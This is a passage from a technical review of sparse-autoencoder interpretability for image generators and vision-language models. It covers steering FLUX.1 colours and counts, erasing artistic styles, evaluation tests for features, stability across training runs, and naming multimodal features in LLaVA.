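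The team found these examples by looking at roughly 2,000 features, building about 150 graphs, and pursuing those that suggested a testable explanation. The results therefore show that graphs can lead to useful interventions, but not how often a new graph will.

### A colour test with equal budgets

FLUX.1 often draws a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. Suppressing the red feature together with three associated text features from its graph corrected this far more often than suppressing the red feature alone. But suppressing four features might work better than suppressing one regardless of how the other three were chosen, so Mazur and colleagues also compared methods that all suppressed the red feature and three others, and differed only in how they selected those three. An annotator who didn't know which method was used labelled pictures from eight prompts, with 30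 random starts each.

| Choice of companions | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's lead in producing the requested colour, 82.1% against 76.7%, was not statistically significant. Its advantage was clearer in preserving the object, which it destroyed in 13.8% of pictures compared with 21.7%. However, when a vision-language model labelled the same pictures, that gap shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 and was no longer significant.

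A single prompt also accounts for nearly all the damage the graph's features did. They destroyed the object in all 30 pictures of a blue strawberry, which is 12.5% of the 240 pictures, so they destroyed only about three of the other 210 objects. Perhaps a strawberry without its usual associations is hard to recognise as one. With only eight prompts, adding or removing one such case can change the ranking. The team had also already used the graph's features successfully on three of the eight prompts.

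The graph's lead over the most frequent companions was larger on the other two models. On FLUX.1 Dev, the graph fixed 81.9% of the pictures that had started with the wrong colour, compared with 62.7% for the most frequent companions, and destroyed 7.2% of the objects, compared with 31.3%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it fixed 65.7%, compared with 41.4%, but still destroyed a third of the objects. Only the vision-language model labelled these pictures. Overall, the graph seems to yield better companions, although the evidence on the original model is limited.

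The interventions were extreme. A strength of −80 multiplies a feature's activation by −80, so a feature that normally adds a little red subtracts a lot of red instead. Milder settings can fail in other ways. Strengthening "right" and weakening "left" in the text stream moved a red object to the right half of the picture in 85% of cases at strength 10. At strength 3, almost nothing moved, and at strength 30, most pictures were unrecognisable. A control that needs such careful adjustment would be awkward to offer to users.

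### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure aims to stop a generator from producing something, such as an artist's style, while leaving everything else unchanged. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) train an SAE without labels on a diffusion model's activations after cross-attention. They then look for the features that belong to the unwanted concept and alter those features during generation, without changing the model's weights.

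Xu and colleagues adapted this selection rule to pick one feature for a style. They average each feature's activation over pictures in that style, divide by the total for all features, and subtract the same share for other styles:

$$\mathrm{score}_i=\frac{\bar z_i^{\,style}}{\sum_j\bar z_j^{\,style}}-\frac{\bar z_i^{\,other}}{\sum_j\bar z_j^{\,other}}$$

For example, a feature that supplies 3% of the activation in Van Gogh pictures and 0.2% elsewhere scores 0.028. A feature for faces scores zero if it supplies 5% in both, even though it is more active. The rule therefore avoids features that the generator needs for every style.

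During generation, their version multiplies the chosen feature by a negative number wherever its activation is above a threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The threshold is meant to avoid altering pictures that contain little of the style. The method adds only the resulting difference to the generator's activations, so whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct is unchanged.

Cywiński and Deja report that their method achieves state-of-the-art results on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for erasing styles and objects, can remove several concepts in sequence, and is robust to adversarial attacks. Generation takes about 10% longer with the method, and training the SAE requires a lot of storage for activations. The method can sometimes erase a concept that was absent from the SAE's training data, but less accurately.

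Xu and colleagues measured the effects in more detail, though with one feature per style and different generators. They adapted three measures from UnlearnCanvas: how often a classifier no longer recognised the unwanted style, how often it still recognised the other styles, and how often an object classifier still recognised the objects. Among SAEs that scored at least 90% on the last two, the best suppressed the unwanted style in 53.8% of SANA-Sprint's pictures and 44.0% of Nitro-1-PixArt's. When a feature chosen for a different style was suppressed instead, the classifier failed to recognise the unwanted style in only 3.5% and 1.2%. The features are clearly related to their styles, but even with the best SAEs, about half of the pictures kept the unwanted style.

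Results varied widely between styles, which the averages don't show. On SANA-Sprint, the method worked well for mosaics but barely at all for neon lines, while on Nitro-1-PixArt it worked well for neon lines but barely for mosaics. The researchers also chose the best of 15 SAEs for each generator using the same scores they report, so scores on new styles would probably be lower. Some SAEs suppressed the target style more strongly, but usually while considerably degrading the other styles or the objects.

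Even the preservation scores are lenient, since the object test would count a different dog in a different pose as a success. The style classifier released with UnlearnCanvas recognised less than 10% of the styles in these generators' pictures, so Xu and colleagues trained their own and restricted the test to ten styles that it could identify reliably. An erasure score from the original classifier would have been meaningless, because that classifier would have missed most styles before anyone erased them.

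### Fixing the concepts in advance

Erasure may be incomplete because the SAE spreads a concept over several features. *SAEmnesia* (2025) criticizes *SAeUron* on this point, arguing that training without labels matches concepts to features only weakly, so erasure requires more computation. It proposes supervised SAEs, which learn from concept labels. The concern is reasonable, given that written text took up 495 features in one of Joseph and colleagues' SAEs for CLIP.

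Supervision removes some of the appeal of SAEs because, as with a linear probe, someone has to list the concepts and label examples before training. This matters little to a company with a fixed list of styles to remove, but it is a serious limitation for an auditor who wants to know what a generator has learned beyond the listed concepts.

Labels also can't simplify how the generator stores a style. If the generator stores it along several directions and an SAE assigns it to one feature, removing that feature may leave part of the style behind. Testing this would require comparing supervised and unsupervised SAEs on the same generator, changing the same number of features and allowing the same amount of damage to other content.

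It also matters where in the model the SAE is applied. Concept Steerers, another method from 2025, trains its SAE on the text embeddings before they reach the denoising network. *SAEmnesia* calls this effective but argues that changing only the text embeddings can be suboptimal, because content can also come from deeper in the model. Mazur and colleagues' timing results suggest a related limit, since changing text features after the first two of four steps had no effect on the cat.

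### Using features to find faults

Features can also help explain why a generator fails. FLUX.1 often draws the wrong number of objects, and Mazur and colleagues traced a feature for "several things" back to the text stream. For "three red apples", the resulting graph contained mainly features for "three", with some activity for "two" and "several". For "five red apples", it contained features for every number from two to eight.

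They then strengthened the features for different numbers on prompts that asked for five objects. Without this change, the pictures contained 5.31 objects on average. Strengthening "three" gave an average of 4.33, "five" gave 6.44, and "seven" gave 8.05. Features for larger numbers produced more objects, but strengthening "five" made the count less accurate. The text features therefore seem to represent approximate quantity, and the miscounting is not simply due to a weak feature for "five".

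The prompt "a room without a cat" failed for a different reason. Features for emptiness were active in the text stream, so the model had represented the negation in some form. But strengthening them left the cat out of only 12.5% of pictures, compared with 8.75% without any change, while suppressing the text features for "cat" removed it from all 80 pictures. A probe on the text stream alone would not have revealed that the emptiness features had little effect on the image. Mazur and colleagues also cite DiffLens, which uses SAE features in a U-Net's bottleneck to find and reduce social bias related to gender, age and race.

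A feature can also serve as a detector. Xu and colleagues used a labelled set of generated pictures to select the SANA-Sprint feature most closely associated with nudity, then tested it on 118 new pictures with different scenes and prompt templates. Given a random picture with nudity and a random picture without it, the feature ranked the one with nudity higher about 98% of the time. That is very accurate for one feature with no further training, but finding it required labels, and the test pictures all came from the same generator. The researchers present the result as a controlled demonstration, not a working content filter.

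Finding concepts that a generator leaves out requires a different comparison, because a picture doesn't activate a feature for something it lacks. An auditor would have to collect real photographs and generate pictures from their captions, then run both sets through the same image encoder and SAE. If an "umbrella" feature were active in 3% of the photographs but only 0.3% of the generated pictures, the generator would probably be omitting umbrellas, and the reverse would suggest that it overproduces them. The auditor would still need to look at the pictures, since a difference in lighting or style could also make the feature less active. This audit can only find missing concepts for which the SAE has a working feature, so a dictionary with 280 live features would miss most omissions, however well it reconstructed the activations.

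## How can we tell whether a decomposition is right?

Nobody has a list of the concepts that CLIP or FLUX.1 encodes, so researchers can't check a decomposition directly. They rely on indirect tests, some much weaker than others. From weakest to strongest, they check whether the features rebuild the activations, whether the images that activate a feature look alike, whether people agree that they do, whether the features help with a task, and whether changing a feature has the effect they would expect from its name.

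### Reconstruction with a known answer

With artificial data, the researcher knows the correct decomposition. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding about 20 of them together. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones. These settings matched the data, which nobody can guarantee with a real network.

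When every direction was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered three of the 3,200 directions, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were far more common than others, as in real data, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three kinds between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

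An SAE can therefore rebuild most of the data from mostly wrong directions. The concepts in a real network aren't random directions, so these percentages don't carry over to CLIP. But Xu and colleagues' SAE had near-perfect reconstruction and hardly any usable features, which suggests that image generators have a similar problem.

### Do the activating images look alike?

Most papers on vision SAEs show the images that most strongly activate a feature and let the reader judge. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) criticises this heavy reliance on images and notes that most studies look mainly at the later layers. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports that this method works only for features tied to a particular place in the image.

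Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, turned the visual check into a number, the monosemanticity score. They embed a large set of images with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, and compute the cosine similarity s between every two images n and m. For each feature, they rescale the activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The score is the average similarity of all the pairs, weighted by the product of the two rescaled activations ã:

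$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}$$

The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but its text describes a weighted average, and the reported scores close to 1 make sense only for a weighted average.

Suppose two parrot pictures have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to a picture of a ruler. A feature fully active for the parrots and inactive for the ruler scores 0.9. If it is also fully active for the ruler, it scores (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.37.

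To see whether people agree with the score, Pach and colleagues recruited 71 people online, showed them pairs of image sets, and asked which set in each pair looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Each set contained the 16 images that most activated one unit, either an SAE feature or one of CLIP's own neurons. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was above 90% when the two scores differed by more than 0.5 but only about 56% when they differed by less than 0.1, so small differences in score are a poor guide to which set people will find more focused.

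The study tested similarity, which isn't quite the same as having one meaning. A feature for "red" might respond to cars, apples and dresses. It represents a single concept, but an encoder that mainly compares objects would rate its images as dissimilar, so the feature's score would be low.

### SAE features against raw neurons

By this score, SAE features are far more monosemantic than the neurons of CLIP's last layer. K is the number of features the SAE may use per image.

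| Units | Explained variance | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, K = 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| SAE, K = 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| SAE, K = 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| SAE, K = 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |
| Raw neurons | – | 0.01 |

Allowing fewer active features raises the score but worsens the reconstruction, so an SAE can score high by leaving out information. Even in an SAE with no more features than the layer has neurons, about 90% of the features scored above the raw neurons. Pach and colleagues conclude that sparsity itself, not just the larger number of units, separates the concepts.

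However, the way the comparison weights images puts raw neurons at a disadvantage. An SAE feature is inactive for most images, so those images get a weight of zero. But a raw neuron has a positive or negative value for every image, and after rescaling, a typical image may have a weight of about 0.5. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 for 100 koala pictures and 0.5 for the other 49,900 pictures in a set. Pairs of koala pictures then make up about 0.002% of the total weight, so the neuron's score is essentially the average similarity between random pictures.

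The published numbers fit this explanation. The last layer's raw neurons have an average score of 0.0135 and a standard deviation of only 0.0002, as if they all responded equally to everything. When a CLIP model measures the similarities instead of DINOv2, raw neurons average 0.48 and SAE features average between 0.54 and 0.62. Surkov and colleagues compared only strongly activating pictures in SDXL Turbo and also found SAE features more coherent than neurons, but only modestly. The user study could be a fairer comparison because people saw only the most strongly activating images, but its published results don't separate raw neurons from SAE features.

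The best scores are less informative than the averages, because the maximum tends to rise with the number of features and a feature that is active for only a few nearly identical pictures can get a perfect score. In the widest dictionaries, with 64 times as many features as the layer has dimensions, the best feature scored a perfect 1.00. The average for one of the two SAE types peaked at 0.23 with four times as many features as dimensions, then fell to 0.13 in the widest dictionary.

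### Broad concepts

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used a test that doesn't penalise broad concepts. WordNet, a database of word meanings, arranges the ImageNet classes in a tree, so that orcas and grey whales both come under "whale". For each feature, they listed the classes that activate it and found the smallest branch of the tree containing them all. The feature's coverage is the share of that branch's classes that activate it. A feature that every kind of whale activates, and nothing else does, has a coverage of 1. If a teapot also activates it, the smallest branch becomes very large and the coverage falls to nearly 0.

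SAEs trained on all 40 layers of DINOv2 produced 491,520 features, of which 479 had a coverage above 0.99, compared with six of the same number of random directions and none of the 61,440 original neurons. Those from one late layer include features for whales, woodwind instruments and warships. The SAEs clearly found something that random directions don't, but only about one feature in a thousand met that threshold. Most of the others may be for colours, textures or parts of objects, which a test based on a tree of ImageNet classes can't identify.

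### Are SAE features more useful than a simple probe?

If SAE features correspond to the concepts a network uses, they should make good inputs for a classifier. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on language models under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and mislabelled examples. Peirone and colleagues cite the paper for the objection that SAE features may only match simple baselines. A classifier trained on the original activations has an advantage because an SAE discards part of each activation.

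Olson and colleagues made a similar comparison for vision. They trained one linear classifier on an encoder's original embeddings of ordinary ImageNet photographs and another on SAE features of the same embeddings. They then tested both classifiers on other kinds of pictures of the same classes.

| Test pictures | DINOv2 | DINOv2 SAE | CLIP | CLIP SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 83.2% | 83.8% | 79.7% | 81.9% |
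| New photographs | 75.0% | 75.5% | 70.2% | 72.5% |
| Sketches | 62.2% | 63.4% | 53.5% | 53.8% |
| Deliberately hard photographs | 58.2% | 61.8% | 42.1% | 39.6% |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2% | 66.3% | 57.5% | 55.8% |

Averaged over the four unfamiliar sets, accuracy fell slightly with SAE features, from 67.6% to 66.7% for DINOv2 and from 55.8% to 55.4% for CLIP. With a third encoder, a ResNet, SAE features did worse on all five sets. These results don't support the team's claim of striking evidence that SAEs improve generalisation to new kinds of pictures. The team acknowledges that more tuning of the classifiers might have raised the scores of the original embeddings. In both language and vision, then, SAE features give no consistent advantage when the classes are known and labelled.

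One reply is the title of a paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. For example, nobody would have thought to train a probe for the reddish backgrounds that Dreyer and colleagues found in the melanoma pictures. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs, but it gives up the claim that they are the best way to detect or control known concepts.

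### Steering LLaVA through its vision encoder

Interventions provide stronger evidence. LLaVA receives its images through a CLIP encoder, so changing a feature in CLIP should change what LLaVA writes. Pach and colleagues tested this without altering any of LLaVA's weights:

1. Train an SAE on the visual tokens in a late layer of CLIP.
2. Run an image through CLIP and decompose every visual token.
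3. Set one feature to a chosen value α in all the tokens and leave the other features as they are.
4. Rebuild the tokens with the SAE's decoder and pass them to the language model.

In one example, they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they increased a feature for pencils, the poem began to mention the attributes of pencils and was eventually only about pencils. Negative values suppressed concepts. As they lowered a feature for knives below zero, LLaVA first described the knives on a cutting board as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still mentioning the board and the strawberries.

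For a larger test, they asked LLaVA to describe an image in exactly one word while setting 1,000 features to 100, one at a time. They measured the CLIP similarity between the answer and the 16 images that most activated the feature. With a white image, steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. ImageNet pictures average 0.283 with their own class names and 0.185 with random ones, so steering moved the answers from about a quarter to about three-quarters of the way between the random and correct-name scores. The result was almost the same with ImageNet photographs as input, although that test used only ten features.

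This is good evidence that many of the features carry content LLaVA can use, although the pencil feature wouldn't be at 100 in every part of a real photograph of a pencil.

Olson and colleagues also steered Stable Diffusion, using an SAE on its text encoder. A multimodal language model compared pictures made with and without each feature and named the difference, for example "elderly" or "sunglasses". New steered pictures had a CLIP similarity of 0.216 to the original prompt and 0.228 to the prompt with the name added. The increase is statistically significant but small, and the published comparison doesn't show whether adding the name would also raise the similarity for unsteered pictures. The team found Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, much harder to steer.

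### Interpretable features that don't steer

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the interpretability and steerability of all 65,536 features of an SAE trained on LLaVA's CLIP encoder. They compared each feature's activations over many images with CLIP's scores for each of 1,197 concepts on the same images. They named the feature after the best-matching concept and used the closeness of the match as its interpretability score. To score steerability, they set the feature to a high value with a white image as input, asked LLaVA for one word, and measured how similar that word's meaning was to the feature's name. They counted a score as high if it was above the average for all features.

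| | High steerability | Low steerability |
|---|---|---|
| High interpretability | 18.8% | 19.9% |
| Low interpretability | 25.0% | 36.3% |

About half of the interpretable features could steer LLaVA, compared with 41% of the others. If the two properties were unrelated, 17.0% of features would have both. The actual figure was 18.8%, barely more than chance. The weak link is surprising because both scores depend on the name given to the feature, so a wrong name should lower both.

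The 19% figure for useful features depends heavily on the steerability cutoff. In an appendix, Kulkarni and colleagues lowered that cutoff to the average for CLIP's own neurons, and the share rose to 29%. About three-quarters of the interpretable features then counted as steerable, but so did 71% of the others. Interpretability and steerability are only weakly related with either cutoff.

A feature's steerability also seems to depend on the model that receives it. Across 1,329 concepts, there was a correlation of only 0.06 between how well a concept steered LLaVA and how well it steered UnCLIP, an image generator that takes an image embedding as input. The two systems use different CLIP models and layers, which may partly explain the low correlation. Even so, a feature's failure to steer one model is weak evidence that it doesn't represent its concept.

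Many concepts also had no matching feature. The SAE's features covered 96% of the 1,197 simple visual concepts, but only 55% to 73% of two longer lists related to ImageNet, even though the SAE had been trained on ImageNet. This measure can overstate coverage, because every feature receives a name even if none fits well. It can also understate coverage, because a feature that could have been named "puppy" may already be named "dog".

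Kulkarni and colleagues propose the concept-bottleneck SAE as a remedy. They delete the features with the lowest combined scores, keep about 30,000, and add units for concepts on a user's list that the remaining features don't cover. They use CLIP's scores for each concept as the training target, so no human has to label images.

| Units | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.203 |
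| Features they kept | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| New units | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Finished model | 0.244 | 0.250 |

Nearly all of the average improvement comes from deleting features that scored badly on much the same measures. The new units matter more because they cover missing concepts. As expected from their training, they are easier to interpret than the features the team kept, but they are worse at steering.

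### Different runs find different features

If an SAE discovered the true features of a network, training it again should give the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this on language models. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. An algorithm paired each feature in one SAE with one in the other to make the paired directions as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

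By this definition, two SAEs with about 32,000 features shared 42% of them on a small model, Pythia 160M. Two SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30% on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret, so each SAE had missed meaningful features that another found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of what the model uses.

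In vision, Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the most active features of SigLIP2 were stable and the rest were not. But two features can point the same way and still be active in different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared their effects. He removed a feature from a vision encoder, separately removed its match from another SAE, and recorded the two changes in the encoder's output, δ and δ′. The error is

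$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of the matched pairs passed across three settings, which differed in the encoder (DINOv2 or SigLIP), the layer and the number of features.

Li could predict nearly all of the outcomes from the same error at the layer where he removed the features. There it equals

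$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two features' activations over all the image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If r is 1, a pair passes only when cρ is at least 0.875. With c = 0.7, the cutoff that Paulo and Belrose used, the error would be 0.6 even if both features were equally active on exactly the same patches. Features that count as shared by their directions can thus still have quite different effects.

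Li's SAEs were small, with at most 6,144 features, and were trained on only 4,000 images. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap between runs and that larger dictionaries reduced it, so runs of a large vision SAE could overlap more or less than Li's did.

One way to make SAEs more stable across runs is to constrain the dictionary. The archetypal SAEs of Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), designed for large vision models, require every feature direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which leaves less room for runs to differ. Li cites later work by Brzozowski and Chung that traced the stability of these SAEs to how they are initialised and how stability is measured. If that is right, the constraint explains less of the stability. Stability also doesn't prove that the features are correct, because SAEs that start from the same weights could all learn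 the same wrong features.

### Random controls

Another worry is that an SAE would produce plausible features whatever activations it was given. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states such a result for language models in its title. One possible explanation is that some of the structure in the activations comes from the data. In an untrained vision encoder, for instance, patches of blue sky would produce similar activations because their pixels are similar, and an SAE might find a coherent "blue" feature that the network never learned.

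Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the SAE instead of the network. In one version, the feature directions kept their random starting values. In another, they could turn by up to 37 degrees, and in a third, the encoder weights stayed random. On language models, these SAEs came close to fully trained ones on four standard tests:

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
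| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classification from few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results cast serious doubt on the tests, but they don't show that SAEs learn nothing. A direction that turns by 37 degrees can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concept that was initially perpendicular to it, which is far above chance in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. In the other two versions, either the encoder or the decoder could still learn.

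The closest controls for vision also randomise the dictionary and leave the encoder trained, so they don't resolve the worry about untrained networks. Li trained SAEs with fixed random directions on DINOv2. In one layer, these SAEs left 18.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.5% for ordinary SAEs, and used about twice as many features per patch. When he matched features from ordinary SAEs to the random directions, none of the pairs passed his test of effects. Such pairs are easy to reject, since a random direction is rarely close to any particular feature, but the result confirms that pairs can fail the test. Random directions also did far worse than SAE features on Olson and colleagues' test of broad concepts.

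### Concepts that may not be directions

All of these methods could also be designed to find the wrong kind of object. Suppose a vision encoder stored hue as a circle, the way some language models store the days of the week. An SAE could represent the circle with six features spaced 60 degrees apart, with two neighbours active for any hue. Another run could represent it equally well with the six features rotated by 30 degrees. The closest directions in the two runs would have a cosine similarity of 0.87, and each feature would be active for a different range of hues, so none of them would pass Li's test. Both runs would represent the circle correctly, but the individual features would be arbitrary.

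Paulo and Belrose suggest that nonlinear features might explain some of the disagreement between runs in this way. Li cites a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that groups of features span the same subspaces from run to run even where single features don't match, as we would expect from the hue example. Researchers might therefore get more reliable results by comparing and naming groups of features.

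Fel, Wang and colleagues make a more detailed proposal for vision in *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025). They trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2 and found that the representations were partly dense and the feature directions less spread out than expected under superposition. They suggest that each visual token is a sum of several mixtures, for example one of animals, one of colours and one of textures. The weights within each mixture add up to 1, so a concept such as "rabbit" is a point or region among the possible animal mixtures rather than a direction that extends without limit.

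If this is correct, an SAE can still detect rabbits, but steering should work only up to a certain strength. Moving a token towards "rabbit" would replace another animal in the mixture, but pushing it further would produce an activation that no picture could cause. The proposal is still a hypothesis. Damaged outputs from strong steering don't confirm it, because they could also occur if concepts were ordinary directions and the values were larger than any the network had processed.

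## What do multimodal language models require, and what has been found?

Suppose someone gives LLaVA a photograph of a dog on a beach and asks what the animal is doing. LLaVA produces its answer as follows:

1. The vision encoder, usually CLIP's, computes a visual token for each patch of the photograph. A picture of 336 × 336 pixels, cut into patches of 14 × 14, gives 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens.
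2. The projection layer converts every visual token into a vector of the length that the language model uses for words.
3. The program places the converted tokens in one sequence with the tokens of the question.
4. The language model processes the whole sequence, layer by layer. Its attention heads copy information between positions, so the token for "animal" can come to encode "dog".
5. The last layer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The program chooses a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again until the answer is complete.

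A sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the vision encoder covers only step 1. Pach and colleagues used such an SAE to change LLaVA's answers, but its features don't show what the language model does with the information it receives.

An SAE inside the language model raises problems that an SAE on CLIP doesn't. The same layer contains visual tokens and word tokens, so the dictionary has to cover both. Visual tokens match no entry in the model's vocabulary, and CLIP's text encoder can't be used to name directions in the language model's space, so the features have to be named some other way. A concept can move from an image patch to a word over dozens of layers, so researchers have to link features across layers and positions. The output is also free text, which is harder to score than a class label.

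### Dictionaries for both kinds of token

Reusing an SAE trained on text would take the least compute. *SAE-V* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three models by comparing SAEs trained on text with SAEs trained on documents that mix text and images. LLaVA-NeXT-7B has the design described above. Chameleon-7B has no separate CLIP encoder and converts images directly into tokens for the transformer that also processes words. Anole-7B is a variant of Chameleon that can also generate images. The table gives the average number of active features.

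| Model | SAE trained on text | SAE trained on text and images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.5 | 192.5 |
| Chameleon-7B | 24,757.6 | 50.1 |
| Anole-7B | 62.1 | 50.1 |

On Chameleon, the text SAE used nearly a fifth of its 131,072 features at once, so it barely decomposed the activations. On both Chameleon and Anole, its reconstruction was worse than replacing the activations with zeros. Lou and colleagues attribute this to the many visual tokens that were absent from the SAE's training data.

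The case is less clear for LLaVA-NeXT, where the multimodal SAE reconstructed the activations better, even for plain text, but used about twice as many features, which makes reconstruction easier. Lou and colleagues also trained a text SAE on Mistral-7B, the language model underlying LLaVA-NeXT-7B, and it performed almost exactly like the text SAE trained on LLaVA-NeXT itself. The training data therefore seem to matter more than which of the two models the activations came from.

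In another test, they ranked the patches of ImageNet pictures by how many features were active on each and hid the lower-ranked ones. With only the top quarter visible, LLaVA-NeXT still classified close to 70% of the pictures correctly, far more than with a random quarter. The features are evidently concentrated where the object is. Covering both kinds of token is thus fairly easy if the training data contain both.

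### Naming features with a larger model

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, describe their method as the first automatic way to interpret such features in a multimodal model. They trained an SAE with 131,072 features, 256 of them active per token, on the 25th layer of an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. A model nine times larger, LLaVA-OneVision-72B, then named the features:

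1. Run 46,684 images through LLaVA-NeXT and average each feature's activation over the 576 patches of every image.
2. Keep the five images with the highest average.
3. Black out the patches where the feature is inactive.
4. Ask the larger model what the remaining patches have in common, and let it decline if it sees no pattern.

To check a name, they had a segmentation program outline the named thing and compared the outline with the patches where the feature was active. The average overlap was 0.20, against 0.005 for randomly chosen images. Two people judged 60 names and accepted them 75% of the time, while GPT-4o accepted 89% in a larger sample. These checks used the same kind of strongly activating examples that had produced the names, so they can't show whether a name is too broad. Averaging over the whole image also favours features that cover large areas over features for small things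 such as eyes.

Many of the features represent shapes, colours and patterns, and are active in most images. For one joyful scene, many of these ranked above the "happy" feature, which was only 78th. A person reading the list from the top would see many features for visual details such as texture before reaching any that describe what the picture is about.

Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, tested the names for the first 5,000 features more strictly. They gave CLIP the images each name was based on and checked whether it ranked that name above all the others. CLIP did so for 15% of the names from Zhang and colleagues' method. When Lanza and colleagues also showed the larger model the question and answer that came with each image, the rate rose to 45%.

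However, the new method produced 602 visual or multimodal names, compared with 1,391 for the old one. CLIP ranked about 270 of the new names first, up from about 210 of the old ones, so much of the improvement in the proportion ranked first comes from naming fewer features. Choosing the right name from a shorter list is probably also easier. If the larger model can read the question and answer, it may name the feature after them instead of the patches.

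Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, changed the procedure in another way, by having a model describe each visible region separately and then having a language model summarise the descriptions. At layer 5 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this gave a summary for 98.8% of features, compared with 66.4% when one model was given all the regions together. For a feature associated with Big Ben, the two-step method identified a tall clock tower with a pointed spire, while the direct method identified no common characteristic. The higher rate doesn't prove that the names are better, because a summary can still be wrong.

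### The same concept in images and text

A dictionary that covers both image and text tokens may still use different features for a picture of a dog and the word "dog", as often happens with CLIP. Lanza and colleagues classified a feature as multimodal if its name from images and its name from text had a cosine similarity above 0.8 when measured with both CLIP and ALIGN. Among the first 5,000 features, they found 2,291 textual concepts, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones. The multimodal count depends heavily on the cutoff, rising to 223 at 0.7 and falling to 23 at 0.9.

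Liao and colleagues tried to increase the agreement between images and text by making visual features tidier. In an ordinary SAE, a feature for a park bench may also be active on patches of grass. They therefore divided every image into regions, grouping patches that lie close together and attend to one another, and added two penalties to the SAE's loss:

$$L_{es}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\Big(\sum_{g}s_j^g\Big)^2,\qquad L_{gs}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\sum_{j}s_j^g$$

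N is the number of features and G is the number of regions. Because the penalties depend only on whether a feature is active, not how strongly, s is the square root of the number of patches in region g where feature j is active.

Suppose a feature is active on 16 patches. If they all lie in one region, the sum inside the first penalty is √16 = 4 and its square is 16. If four lie in each of four regions, the sum is 4 × √4 = 8 and its square is 64. The first penalty therefore encourages a feature to stay within one region. The second encourages the patches of a region to share features. If one feature covers all 16 patches of a region, it contributes 4, whereas 16 features with one patch each contribute 16 in total.

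At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. This increase is partly circular, because training rewarded agreement with regions drawn by the same procedure. The comparison of images with text is more informative. In it, a language model judged whether a feature's two summaries described a consistent concept. The values in the last two rows are products of the published rates.

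| Share of features | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal, ordinary SAE | 77.2% | 77.0% | 68.1% | 65.6% |
| Multimodal, structured SAE | 72.1% | 48.2% | 40.4% | 54.9% |
| Consistent among multimodal, ordinary | 29.4% | 32.7% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
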